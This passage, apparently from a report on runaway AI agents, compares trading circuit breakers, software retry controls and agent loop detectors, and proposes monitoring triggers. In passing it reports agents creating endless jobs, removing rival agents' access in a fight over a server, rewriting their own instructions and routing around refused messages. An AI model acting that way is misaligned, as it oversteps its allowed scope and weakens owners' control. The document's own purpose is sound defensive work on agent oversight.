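A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override the warnings with a single click, and overrode them. One warning should have shown that the order's total value was far too high, but because of the same missing data, it showed only that the total could not be found. A second pop-up showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

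The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) distinguishes soft blocks, which a trader can override, from hard blocks, which a trader cannot. Of the 711 warnings, 646 came from soft blocks and 65 from hard blocks. The trader dismissed the whole list, so the soft blocks stopped no orders, but the hard blocks still stopped 58 of the 349 stock orders, worth $248 billion.

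Such a list is almost useless as a control, because hardly anyone will read 40 screens of warnings before a routine sale. If it had been split into 711 separate pop-ups, the trader would probably just have learned to click through them faster. Owners who have to approve an agent's actions face the same problem if they receive hundreds of requests. Adding a line to the agent's context that says it has already sent 40 messages is also only a soft block, because the model may continue anyway.

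The remaining orders went to a program that spread the sales over the rest of the day. This greatly limited the damage, because nobody would have had time to intervene if the program had tried to sell everything at once. Further automatic controls blocked or suspended most of the orders. By the time the trader cancelled the rest at 9:10, about 14 minutes after entering them, the program had sold $1.4 billion, still 24 times the intended amount. European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

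One control suspended sales of a stock if its price had moved by a certain percentage since the order arrived, but it was much weaker than it should have been. Citigroup had raised the percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and hadn't reviewed it since. The control suspended only eight orders. An owner who loosens an agent's limit for a busy week could set the old limit to return automatically.

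The people who were supposed to notice the error missed it. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it failed to act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Staff on that desk were busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and didn't initially connect the fall with Citigroup. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

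The trader found the mistake by comparing the firm's position with the intended one. The firm's risk system should have shown a positive position of about $1.1 billion, but it showed a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. Knight's program didn't make this comparison automatically. The comparison works for both loops and ordinary errors because it doesn't depend on knowing what went wrong.

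The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. Both considered a hard block on the total value of an order the most important missing control. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and its limit at the time of the error, $4 billion, would have stopped the whole order. The London desk limited only the value of each stock, to $2 billion, so an order for 349 stocks could have reached $698 billion within that limit. Within two weeks, Citigroup had added the $4 billion limit in London and cut the limit for each stock to $250 million. The desk still depends on the limit for the total, because 349 stocks at the lower figure could add up to $87 billion.

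## Circuit breakers in markets and software: how they work and when they make things worse

The five-second pause in the flash crash came from a circuit breaker, a control that automatically halts activity when a measurement crosses a limit and lets it resume only under set conditions. Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers since 1988. Programmers later borrowed the name for a control that stops one program from calling another that keeps failing. Both fields have used circuit breakers long enough to show that a badly designed one can do harm, but no comparable record exists yet for AI agents.

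### Halting a market or a single share

US exchanges introduced market-wide halts after share prices fell by more than 20% on one day in October 1987. The SEC's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* summarises the current rules, which are based on how far the S&P 500 index has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day.

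A separate system called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), which the SEC approved in 2012 in response to the flash crash, covers individual shares. It prevents trades outside a price band around a reference price, which is normally the average price over the last five minutes. The band is 5% either way for most large companies and 10% for most smaller ones. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a large company's share that has a reference price of $25.00 and can therefore trade between $23.75 and $26.25.

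Suppose the cheapest offer to sell this share falls to $23.75 at 11:00:00. The share enters a limit state, in which people can still buy at $23.75 but nobody can sell for less. If buyers take everything on offer at that price within 15 seconds, or the sellers withdraw, trading continues. Otherwise the exchange pauses trading in it at 11:00:15 for five minutes. In 2025, US shares and funds entered a limit state 97,195 times and the exchanges paused trading 10,763 times, so about nine in ten limit states ended within 15 seconds without a pause.

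A steady slide can avoid triggering a pause because the band moves with the price. If a share loses 1% a minute and trades come at an even rate, its price stays about 2.5% below its five-minute average. The reference price can lag a little further behind because it updates only when it would change by at least 1%, but the gap stays below 5%. After an hour the share has lost 45% of its value without a pause. Market-wide halts don't have this weakness because they measure from a fixed point. A limit on an agent's messages that adjusts to its recent activity would have the same weakness, so it needs a fixed limit alongside it.

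The exchanges chose a different design for the night, when far fewer people trade. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), they expect to start using overnight price bands on 6 December 2026. The bands begin 20% below the lower of the day's closing price and the last sale price as of 7:45 p.m., and 20% above the higher of the two. A share that closed at $50 and last sold for $52 could trade overnight between $40 and $62.40. Trading doesn't pause automatically when the price reaches the edge of the band. The exchange that lists the share can halt it, but the halt then lasts for the rest of the night, so that the share reopens when more people are likely to be trading.

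### Over a thousand halts in one morning

On 24 August 2015, halts on individual securities made it harder to work out what many exchange-traded funds (ETFs) were worth. An ETF holds assets, often shares, and its own units trade like shares. Its price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. To do so, they need to know what the holdings are worth and be able to trade them.

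InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* explains that nearly half of the securities held by the funds did not start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened that morning, because of safeguards against a sudden sell-off. As a result, traders often couldn't tell exactly what a fund was worth. For example, a fund might hold two shares that were each worth $50 the day before. If one has opened at $45 and the other could open anywhere between $40 and $50, the fund is worth between $85 and $95, and a cautious trader won't pay more than $85 for it. Such caution pushes the fund's price down, which can trigger a halt in the fund as well.

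The exchanges halted trading 1,278 times, and 1,058 of these halts were in 327 exchange-traded products, a category made up mostly of ETFs. The other 80% of such products had no halts. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports that Mary Jo White, then the SEC's chair, said some exchange-traded products had traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings.

Reopening often failed to settle the price. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 ETFs, 90 of which had at least one halt. Of those 90, only 16 halted just once, while 50 halted more than four times, including one that halted 11 times. A five-minute pause on a fund does little good if the prices traders are waiting for are still missing when it ends.

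Three of the funds track the S&P 500, so they should have behaved almost identically. In two of them, the gap between the best buying and selling prices grew to about six times its normal size. Trading in the third was halted twice, and between the halts its gap exceeded 250 times the normal size. This suggests that the halts made matters worse, but the fund must already have been trading abnormally to trigger the first one. Missing share prices can't explain everything, since the price of a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly even though all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time.

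Agents that depend on one another could have similar trouble. If a circuit breaker stops the agent that checks stock levels, the agent that answers customers may guess the figure or keep requesting it. The circuit breaker therefore needs to send a clear "not available" to every program that relies on the halted agent, and those programs need a rule for what to do next.

### China's four days

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016, after a turbulent fall in share prices the previous year. A 5% move in its main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 7% and the market closed early. The same thing happened on 7 January after less than half an hour of trading, and the authorities suspended the system the next day.

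The limits were too close together. When trading resumed after a 5% fall, traders knew that a further fall of two percentage points would lock them in until the next day. In the US, the market must fall another six points after the first halt to trigger the second, and a further seven to close for the day.

The 5% limit was also tight for a market that moves a lot. If daily changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5%, the index will move by 5% or more on about one day in 22, or roughly once a month. With a standard deviation of 1%, it would almost never do so. Real markets produce more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, but a limit that suits one market still can't just be copied to another. For the same reason, an agent that normally sends three messages a day needs a different limit from one that sends 3,000.

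*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the trading halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility and speculation.

### Do traders rush to get out before a halt?

Someone who may need to sell shares this afternoon has a reason to sell now if trading could halt in ten minutes. When many people do this, the price falls faster and the halt becomes more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

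This feedback works like the loop gain in a chain of replies. Suppose that, far from the limit, each 1% fall prompts enough selling to lower the price by another 0.2%. Bad news that initially lowers the price by 1% then lowers it by 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25%, in total. If fear of a halt raises the 0.2% to 0.6%, the total fall becomes 2.5%.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a mathematical model of a market with and without a circuit breaker. With a circuit breaker, price swings grew sharply as the market approached the limit that triggers a halt. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, explains that a halt makes shares riskier to hold because investors can't respond to news until trading resumes. Prices then have to fall further before anyone will buy from nervous holders. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in E-mini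 trades from 2013 to 2020, where swings grew faster as the market got closer to the limit.

That evidence fits the magnet effect but can't fully prove it, because bad news both brings a market closer to its limit and makes prices swing. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied shares with daily price ceilings and found that, by one measure, the pull of the ceiling became six times as strong when the market index was within 3% of triggering a halt. It has a similar problem, because it relied on a few shares that rose to their ceilings during a market collapse, which are unlikely to be typical.

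The best-documented US halts came in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the market fell by 7% on four days within two weeks. The exchanges, which run the circuit breakers, and the industry's regulator studied the halts in *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). They concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, since price swings quickly subsided after trading resumed. The WFE, a trade association of exchanges, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts rather than rush to sell.

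Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening. On 16 March the market reached the limit after one second, which left no time to rush to sell shares before the halt, although futures had been trading all night. Traders had much time to see a halt coming only on 18 March, when the market started falling at about 10:45 a.m. and reached the limit at 12:56 p.m. That single case isn't enough to establish whether the magnet effect exists.

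The halts didn't stop the market from falling. It closed down 7.6% on 9 March, 9.5% on 12 March and 12% on 16 March. On 18 March it fell further after reopening but recovered to close down 5.2%. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that people also bought more of the hardest-hit shares. Hui Chen, one of the economists who studied the magnet effect, told Vereckey that the market had shown no obvious signs of dysfunction before the halts and would probably have been fine without them. This is a reasonable criticism of the 7% limit, because a fall of that size may be a sensible response to a pandemic. A halt is easier to justify when buyers have disappeared, as they had in 2010, than when many people have changed their minds about what companies are worth.

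A circuit breaker triggered by how volatile the price is, instead of how far it has fallen, responds more directly to disorder and might also be harder to anticipate. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, this kind of halt reduces the magnet effect.

An agent might show something like the magnet effect if its context included a countdown to a halt. A model with three messages left before a pause might send all three at once to finish its task. Keeping the count in the surrounding software, where the agent can't see it, would prevent this, but the agent then couldn't plan its work around the limit.

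### Limits on the trader

Regulators also require controls at each firm, which can stop one faulty program while other firms keep trading. Under the SEC's market access rule, which Knight Capital broke, these controls must block orders that appear to be duplicates, and the broker must control them so that a customer can't loosen them. Many AI agents lack this separation. Ash, for instance, could rewrite its own instructions, so a limit in those instructions was only as reliable as the model itself.

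The EU's equivalent, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2016), is more explicit about repetition. It requires firms to count how many times a trading strategy has run. After a number of repeats that the firm sets in advance, its trading system must be "automatically disabled until re-enabled by a designated staff member". The version in British law, *Resilience of Trading Systems*, uses the same words.

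This is probably the most useful market rule for runaway agents, because it counts repetitions whether or not they succeed. With a limit of 50 rounds, the label fight on GitHub would have stopped long before it left thousands of entries, even though every label change worked as intended. It would also have stayed stopped until a person intervened, whereas a market reopens after 15 minutes.

The regulation lets each firm set its own limit, and a good limit is hard to choose. A limit on trades per customer order would have stopped Knight's program almost immediately, whereas a limit on the firm's total trades might have halted trading on a normal morning. A limit on an agent should likewise count actions per task, conversation or bug report, and the count should carry over from one run to the next. Somebody also has to check why the agent stopped before switching it back on, which becomes unlikely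 at 30 restarts a day.

Firms must also have a kill function, which immediately cancels any or all of their unfilled orders. To use it selectively, they have to know which program and which trader or client sent each order. The two workflows in the label fight acted through the same GitHub account, so blocking the account would have stopped both, along with anything else that used it. A kill function for agents should stop the current run and also cancel queued messages and scheduled jobs.

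Several other EU requirements deal with the people who respond. Alerts must appear within five seconds of an event, and firms must regularly test whether they can reach the responsible staff outside working hours. They must also test their controls once a year with twice the highest message traffic of the previous six months. This is sensible because a runaway program produces unusually heavy traffic just when the monitoring needs to work.

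Even a good control can leave part of a system running. When US shares stopped trading in March 2020, staff at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted the related futures by hand after hearing the announcement on a conference call. That took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during these delays. Similarly, an owner who disconnects an agent from Discord may forget that it also has an email account.

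### The three states of a software circuit breaker

Michael Nygard, a software engineer, popularised the software circuit breaker in his book *Release It!* (2007). The breaker sits between a program and a service it calls, such as a database, and has three states. When closed, like a closed electrical circuit, it lets calls through. When open, it rejects every call immediately without contacting the service. After a waiting period, it becomes half-open and lets one test call through. If the test succeeds, the breaker closes, and if it fails, the breaker opens again for another waiting period.

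Suppose a program tries to call a service every five seconds. The breaker opens after three failures in a row and stays open for 60 seconds. The service fails at noon and recovers two minutes later.

| Time | State | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 to 12:00:10 | Closed | Three calls fail, and the breaker opens |
| 12:00:15 to 12:01:05 | Open | The breaker refuses 11 calls |
| 12:01:10 | Half-open | One test call fails |
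| 12:01:15 to 12:02:05 | Open | The breaker refuses 11 more calls |
| 12:02:10 | Half-open | One test call succeeds, and the breaker closes |

The program attempted 27 calls, but only five reached the service. Blocking calls gives a struggling service time to recover and saves the program from waiting for answers that won't come, but the program may detect the recovery up to a minute late.

This design would stop many endless retries, but it would not have stopped the conversation between Ash and Flux. Every message arrived, so a breaker that counts failed calls would have stayed closed. A circuit breaker for agents also has to measure something other than failures, such as the number of replies since a person last wrote.

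How the software reports refused calls also matters. If it posts "message refused" in a shared channel, the refusal can trigger another agent, as the login errors did in the Slack loop. If it returns the refusal only to the model, the model may try another way to send the message. The breaker therefore has to cover every route to the same people, including any command line where the agent could run a script.

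The test call needs care too, because a test text message reaches somebody's phone. If the software records successful deliveries as failures, each test will send another unwanted text and then open the breaker again. With a one-minute wait, the software could still send 60 texts an hour. A safer test would only check the connection.

### How retries multiply

Large systems consist of layers that call one another, and each layer may retry on its own. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) gives an example with three layers that each make up to four attempts. When the database beneath them keeps failing, the lowest layer calls it four times for each request it receives. The middle layer sends its request four times, which makes 16 calls, and the top layer does the same, so a single click by a user produces 64 calls to the failing database.

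A language model can add another, unplanned layer of retries. If the model receives an error and requests the same action three more times, the total rises to 256 database calls. The log of the model's output contains only four requests, so an owner who reads that log will badly underestimate the load. The usual remedy is to let only one layer retry. With four attempts at that layer and one at each of the others, the database receives four calls.

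Engineers also lengthen the wait after each failure, typically by doubling it. A program that retries every second makes 86,400 attempts in a day. If it waits one second, then two, then four, with no maximum wait, it makes only 17. But programs that fail together can still retry together. If 1,000 agents lose their connection at once and follow the same schedule, they will all retry after one second, again after three and again after seven. Randomizing the waits spreads these retries out. If each agent instead picks a random moment in the next eight seconds, the service receives about 125 calls a second. A lasting fault, such as an expired login, still requires a maximum number of attempts.

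### When an overload outlasts its cause

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes how a brief trigger can push a system into an overload that sustains itself after the trigger has gone.

A service that can handle 1,000 requests a second might normally receive 700. Each program that calls it gives up after one second and tries once more. A ten-second network fault makes every request fail, so the programs send each one twice, and when the network recovers the service receives 1,400 requests a second, more than it can handle. Requests wait in a queue until the programs that sent them have given up, so the service spends its time on answers that nobody is waiting for. Nearly every request therefore fails and leads to a retry, which keeps the load at 1,400.

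The service would have recovered by itself if its normal load had been 400 requests a second, because twice that is still within its capacity. At 700, it can run well for months and then stay overloaded, even after the network is repaired, until someone turns off the retries or cuts new requests below 500. Bronson and colleagues therefore regard the feedback that sustains the overload as the real cause, and the trigger as less important. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022) later attributed at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade to failures of this kind.

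An agent that answers email could get stuck in a similar way. After a two-day outage, people who haven't heard back write again, and the duplicates delay replies to everyone else, who then write again too. Restarting the agent wouldn't clear the backlog, so its owner would have to merge the duplicates or tell people to wait.

A circuit breaker can end such an overload by refusing enough requests for the service to catch up. But if the software redirects the blocked traffic to another server, the total load doesn't fall, and even a breaker that works correctly can spread the overload. For example, if two servers each run at 60% of capacity and a breaker closes off one, the other has to handle 120% of its capacity and fails as well.

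### Proposals for AI agents

Several organisations have proposed circuit breakers or similar controls for agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, suggests that agents should deal with one another inside controlled markets, with circuit breakers among the safeguards. Unlike any single owner, the operator of such a market could halt a whole group of agents, and so stop both sides of a ping-pong at once. But China's experience shows the danger of halting everyone on a crude measurement, and the fund halts of 2015 show the danger of halting only some participants when others depend on them.

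OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes security guidance for programmers, covers individual systems in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025). To limit failures that spread from one agent to others, it recommends quotas, caps on progress and circuit breakers between the part of an agent that plans and the part that acts. This seems a good place for a breaker because the model can keep reading and drafting while the breaker is open, but nothing it produces reaches the public. The owner can then read the drafts to see whether the model has recovered, which a full shutdown would not allow.

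Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority gives broader advice in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which recommends that organisations prepare ways to take a malfunctioning agent offline and limit the damage it can do. All three documents make recommendations without reporting experimental results, so they don't show how many loops a given limit would catch or how much useful work it would interrupt.

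### What a halt costs

Circuit breakers can do harm by halting useful agents. Suppose an owner's agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day, of which five turn into runaway loops. A circuit breaker stops all five, but it also stops 2% of the others, or about 20 tasks, so only one halt in five is justified. If a justified halt prevents harm *H* and a mistaken one causes harm *C*, the breaker is worth having when 5*H* is greater than 20*C*, that is, when a justified halt prevents more than four times as much harm as a mistaken one causes.

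*H* is probably large enough for an agent that might send hundreds of texts to strangers, but it may not be for one that rearranges its owner's private notes. A mistaken halt is also more disruptive the longer it goes unnoticed. A task that stops at 2 p.m. may wait ten minutes for approval, while one that stops at 11 p.m. may wait until morning.

Stopping an agent in the middle of a task can cause worse problems than a delay. Suppose a breaker opens after an agent has cancelled a traveller's old flight but before it has booked the new one, leaving the traveller without a seat. A rule that blocks all further actions would prevent the agent from taking the one remaining step that would fix this. The EU regulation addresses this problem by requiring firms to be able to shut down a trading program without creating disorderly trading, and to have another way of managing the orders and positions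 it leaves behind.

An agent's owner could design the task so that the new booking comes first, or let the agent complete a pair of linked actions before the halt takes effect. That exception should be narrow, because an agent in an escalating dispute can always describe its next step as necessary to finish the job. The software, not the model, therefore has to define which actions are linked.

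## Monitoring triggers: what to measure, when to slow an agent and when to stop it

A monitoring trigger is a measurable condition that, when met, raises an alert, slows an agent or stops it. An agent's owner has to decide what to measure before choosing a limit. Several agent programs already include triggers for loops, most of which detect a model repeating itself within one run. These would have missed the label fight on GitHub, which probably consisted of more than 2,000 short runs that each finished normally.

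### OpenClaw's detector, old and new

In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* described a detector that kept a list of the agent's last 30 tool calls (requests by the model to use one tool with particular inputs). The detector searched the list for identical calls, two calls that kept alternating, and polling (repeated checks for a change) that found nothing new. It gave a warning at 10 repeats and blocked the call at 20 if the results were also the same. A global breaker at 30 worked even if the owner had switched off the checks for particular patterns.

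The detector was off by default, so an owner who never changed the settings got none of this. OpenClaw recommended it for smaller models but considered it rarely necessary for leading ones. Where possible, the detector counted repeats only within a single run, so that an agent making the same check at every heartbeat wouldn't set off an alarm. But an agent that wakes every half hour and sends the same message once each time would never get past a count of one.

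A separate guard was on by default. When a conversation grew too long for the context, the software summarised the older part and tried again, and the guard then checked the next three calls. Checking at this point makes sense because the summary may omit that the model has already tried something 20 times. The guard ended the run only if all three calls were identical and had identical results, so one different call was enough to let the run continue.

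The July version of OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* adds that the software removed the message ID, the file ID and the time before comparing the results of sent messages. Every delivery gets a new ID, so without this step, 20 copies of one message in a public channel would have had 20 different results and looked like progress.

OpenClaw has since replaced all of this with a simpler guard that is on by default. According to the current version of OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection*, the software compares each tool call only with the previous one. The third identical call in a row still runs, but the software adds a note to the result telling the model to change its approach. At the 20th, it refuses the call and ends the turn (the agent's whole response to a message).

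Switching the guard on for everyone probably gains more than the simpler rule loses. Under the new rule, any different call resets the count, so an agent that kept adding and removing a label would never get past a count of one. The old detector checked for exactly this pattern. The new guard also ignores results, so an agent checking a download as it climbs from 5% to 100% would have to stop at the 20th check, unless its tool is on a list of exceptions for waiting and polling.

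New input from a user also resets the count, so the check misses most chat loops. When two agents answer each other, each message normally arrives as new input and leads to one reply, so neither agent makes three identical calls in a row, however long the exchange continues.

### A limit for each pair of bots

OpenClaw limits exchanges between two bots separately, in the software that receives messages from chat services. It lets a pair exchange 20 events in 60 seconds, counting both directions together, and then suppresses the pair for 60 seconds.

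This limit is generous. Two agents that reply every five seconds exchange only 12 messages a minute, so they would never reach it. The limit also applies to each pair separately, so five agents, which form ten pairs, can together produce 200 events a minute. If every post reaches the four other agents and so counts as four events, that still allows 50 posts a minute in one channel.

A pair that goes over the limit may stop for good, because on Telegram the software drops the excess messages instead of delaying them. If a scheduled job restarts the exchange, the owner might never notice, because the software records dropped messages only in a log.

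The guard also depends on the chat service to identify bots. It doesn't count messages from people's accounts, and it doesn't support iMessage, so it would not have helped Boyd. On Telegram, it misses two bots that post only under a channel's name.

It matters more now than it did in July, when OpenClaw presented accepting other bots' messages as an option. Discord, Mattermost and Slack now accept them by default, subject to the usual rules about mentions and access.

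OpenClaw has a different limit for groups of agents that it coordinates itself. The agents may discuss each incoming message for at most four rounds and 32 agent turns. Because these limits are totals, they stop slow discussions as well as fast ones. They don't cap the number of messages exactly, since an agent can send several in one turn.

### What other detectors count as repetition

OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, compares both actions and results. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* lists five patterns:

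- the same action with the same result four times
- the same action with an error three times
- three messages in a row from the agent without input from a user or meaningful progress
- two pairs of actions and results that alternate for six cycles
- repeated errors because the context is full

The detector is on by default and can halt the run. It ignores differences in IDs and times but compares the reasoning the model wrote before each action, so it might miss a model that repeats a command with a slightly different explanation each time. It also checks only what has happened since the last user message, so in a chat it can miss loops that continue across messages, much as OpenClaw's guard can.

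Gemini CLI checks for repeated text as well as repeated tool calls. According to comments in its source code (Google, 2025), the detector splits the model's output into overlapping chunks of fixed size and calculates a hash for each, a short code that is always the same for the same text. It reports a loop if one chunk keeps recurring at an average distance of no more than five chunk lengths. With 50-character chunks, it could catch a repeated paragraph of 200 characters but not one of 300, because the copies would be too far apart. It skips code blocks, where repetition is normal.

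Neither method catches a model that keeps making the same point in new words. Gemini CLI therefore also asks a language model periodically whether the conversation is stuck. This could catch loops that text comparison would miss, but each check requires a model call and the judgement can be wrong. The detector resets with each new prompt. It also could not detect the label fight in Gemini CLI's own repository, which took place between workflows and outside the program.

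According to *loop_guard.rs* in the coding agent Koda, Gemini CLI responds to repeated calls by first telling the model to take a step back, and it stops the run only if it detects a loop again. The same file describes Claude Code and Codex, two other coding agents, as having no loop detection and trusting the model. That may be reasonable for an agent working on its owner's computer with the owner watching, but it is harder to defend in a public channel, where the loop may come from software that the model can't see.

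OpenRouter, a service that gives programs access to many companies' models, counts repeated calls more strictly. By default, it records a repeated call when the count reaches two, blocks it at three and stops the run at six. According to OpenRouter's *Doom loop detection*, a repeat counts only if the model has seen the result and then tries the same thing again. Five identical calls sent at once therefore count as one. Calls to other tools in between don't reset the count, but changing the inputs does.

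An agent might run a test, edit a file and run the same test again. OpenClaw's rule resets the count after every edit, so the agent can continue indefinitely even if its edits achieve nothing. OpenRouter's rule, read literally, would block the third test run even if each edit fixed something. OpenHands compares the results, which seems better here because the test output should change as the agent makes progress.

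### Eight proposed triggers

An agent that acts in public channels needs triggers that work across runs as well as within them, and that don't depend on identical wording. The thresholds below are untested proposals.

| Signal | Illustrative threshold | Response | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message rate above the agent's own baseline | Cumulative sum above 20 | Slow the agent to its normal rate and alert the owner | A busy day after an announcement |
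| Near-duplicate posts | Fifth post in 24 hours with 80% of its vocabulary in common with an earlier one | Pause posting in that channel | Daily reminders |
| Same action with an unchanged result | Third time, then tenth | Warn the model, then pause the task | Waiting for a slow job |
| Alternation between two accounts or two states | Same change to the same item for the third time, after something undid it | Pause changes to that item | Someone trying out a setting |
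| No message from a person | 30 automatic messages in a conversation, or 24 hours of automatic replies | Pause until a person writes | A long negotiation between agents |
| Posted text that matches an error | First match | Send the text privately to the owner instead | An agent that helps people with error messages |
| Many new recipients | Fourth new recipient in an hour | Hold messages for approval | Invitations the owner asked for |
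| Growing severity or scope | First attempt at an action on the owner's list | Hold the action for approval | An urgent repair |

To detect near-duplicates, the software can divide the number of distinct words two posts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. If each post has ten distinct words and they share nine, the result is 9/11, or 82%, and they count as near-duplicates. If they share eight, the result is 8/12, or 67%, and they don't. The check therefore easily misses short posts with only small changes, but a lower threshold for short posts would flag more ordinary replies such as "Thanks, I'll check".

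The alternation trigger tracks the item as well as the accounts, because both workflows in the label fight used the same account. A rule that looked for two accounts undoing each other's work would have found only one account.

Severity is the hardest signal to measure. Software can't easily tell that one blog post is crueller than another, but it can recognise a command that deletes a file or removes someone's access. The owner's list of commands to watch for should include any that start a scheduled job or background program with no end date, because a single such command looks harmless and can keep a loop running after the conversation ends. A model could flag posts that criticise a named person, and someone would then have to read them.

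All of these counts have to carry over from one run to the next. In *Safety Does Not Compose*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) consider attacks on agents that work through many runs. If a safeguard stops 95% of attacks and its failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure exceeds one half after 14 runs. They also show that a risk score that fades with time lets an attacker wait until it is low enough and try again. Pauses in a slow loop lower a fading count in the same way, even without an attacker.

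### Adding up small excesses

A limit on messages per hour has to be high enough for the agent's busiest normal hour, so it misses a smaller increase that lasts. A cumulative sum, a method that factories have long used to notice when a machine is drifting out of adjustment, adds up the excess from hour to hour:

*S* = max(0, previous *S* + *x* − baseline − slack)

Here *x* is the number of messages in the latest hour, the baseline is the agent's normal hourly number, and the slack is a small excess that the owner is willing to ignore. The sum can't fall below zero, so a quiet night doesn't offset a burst of messages the next morning.

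Suppose the baseline is 4 messages an hour, the slack is 2 and the alarm goes off when *S* exceeds 20.

| Hour | Messages | Messages minus 6 | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| 5 | 15 | 9 | 26 |

The alarm goes off in the fifth hour. A simple limit of 20 messages an hour would have missed the whole episode. A burst of 27 messages would trigger the alarm within an hour, while a steady 7 an hour would take 21 hours. A steady loop of 6 or fewer an hour would never trigger it.

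Real messages come in clusters, which makes false alarms more frequent. A busy day with 10 messages an hour brings the sum to 24 in the sixth hour and sets off the alarm although nothing is wrong. If messages arrived independently at an average of 4 an hour, false alarms would come less than once a century. The owner could use a different baseline for working hours, but shouldn't let it follow the latest traffic. The baseline could then rise along with a slowly growing loop and the alarm would not go off, just as a steadily falling share can stay within a price band that follows its recent price. A new agent has no history, so it needs a low provisional baseline, and the person monitoring it should expect some false alarms in the first weeks.

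### The triggers against the cases

In the label fight, the alternation trigger would have acted first, when the same label was added for the third time. If each round left two label changes and two comments, that was the ninth entry, just under three minutes in at one entry every 19 seconds. The trigger for near-duplicate comments would have raised an alarm after about six minutes. The loop would have taken about 19 minutes to reach the limit of 30 automatic messages, because only half of the entries were comments. Someone would still have had to build software to monitor the whole bug report, since neither workflow kept a record of earlier rounds.

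Whether these triggers would have stopped Boyd's 500 messages depends on facts that nobody has published. If the texts were identical, the near-duplicate trigger would have paused the conversation at the fifth. If the agent wrote to several contacts in quick succession, it would have needed approval for the fourth. A limit on messages sent without human input could have failed completely, because the agent used Boyd's own account and the software might have mistaken any echoes of its messages for messages from him. If the model had requested the same text 20 times in a row, OpenClaw's current guard would have stopped it after 19 had gone out, but any incoming message that started a new turn would have let it begin again.

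The conversation between Ash and Flux is a good test of slow loops if we treat the withdrawn figure of nine days as a hypothetical. At about four messages an hour, the pair would reach the 30-message limit after seven and a half hours. The rate trigger would never fire, since each agent would send only two messages an hour. Duplicate checks would probably miss the loop too, because the wording kept changing. The loop could have been caught much earlier, when Flux created a job to look for Ash's messages indefinitely. A rule that holds such jobs for approval would have applied immediately, both in the hypothetical and in the real exchange, which lasted about an hour.

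In the false alarm with Flux, the limit of 30 would not have been reached, because a person was writing every few messages. The rate trigger might still have gone off if the channel was unusually busy. That would have slowed the agents for a while, a much smaller mistake than taking Flux down, as the owner did.

The three agents that fought over a server would have set off the severity trigger when one of them first tried to remove another's access. The alternation trigger is a useful backup because it would fire when an agent deployed its version of the program for the third time after a rival had displaced it. Anthropic hasn't published how many minutes passed before these steps, so we don't know how soon either trigger would have fired. The limit of 24 hours without a person wouldn't have helped, because the runs lasted only four hours.

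Checking messages for error text would not have helped in any of these cases, but it would have prevented the Slack loop caused by failed logins. OpenClaw's gateway wrote the error text itself, so it could have recognised that text with certainty and kept even the first copy out of the channel.

| Case | Earliest trigger likely to act | When |
|---|---|---|
| Label fight | Alternation | About three minutes |
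| Boyd's messages | Near-duplicates or new recipients | Fifth copy or fourth new contact |
| Ash and Flux | Scope | When Flux created the endless job |
| False alarm with Flux | Possibly the rate trigger | Unknown |
| Fight over the server | Severity | First attempt to remove access |
| Login errors in Slack | Matching errors | First post |

These results make the rules look better than they are, because it is easy to write a rule that catches a known case. The list of severe actions is the clearest example. It includes endless jobs and lockouts because earlier agents created them, but the next agent may do damage with an action that nobody has listed.

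### Warning, slowing, pausing and halting

A mistaken trigger does much less harm if the response is mild. The mildest response is a warning in the model's context, such as the note OpenClaw adds at the third identical call. A false warning does almost no harm, but warnings are unreliable because a stuck model may keep repeating the call anyway. Gumaan found that telling small models not to repeat a failed request didn't make them repeat it less. A warning suits noisy signals like the one from Duan and colleagues' classifier, whose alarms were mostly false.

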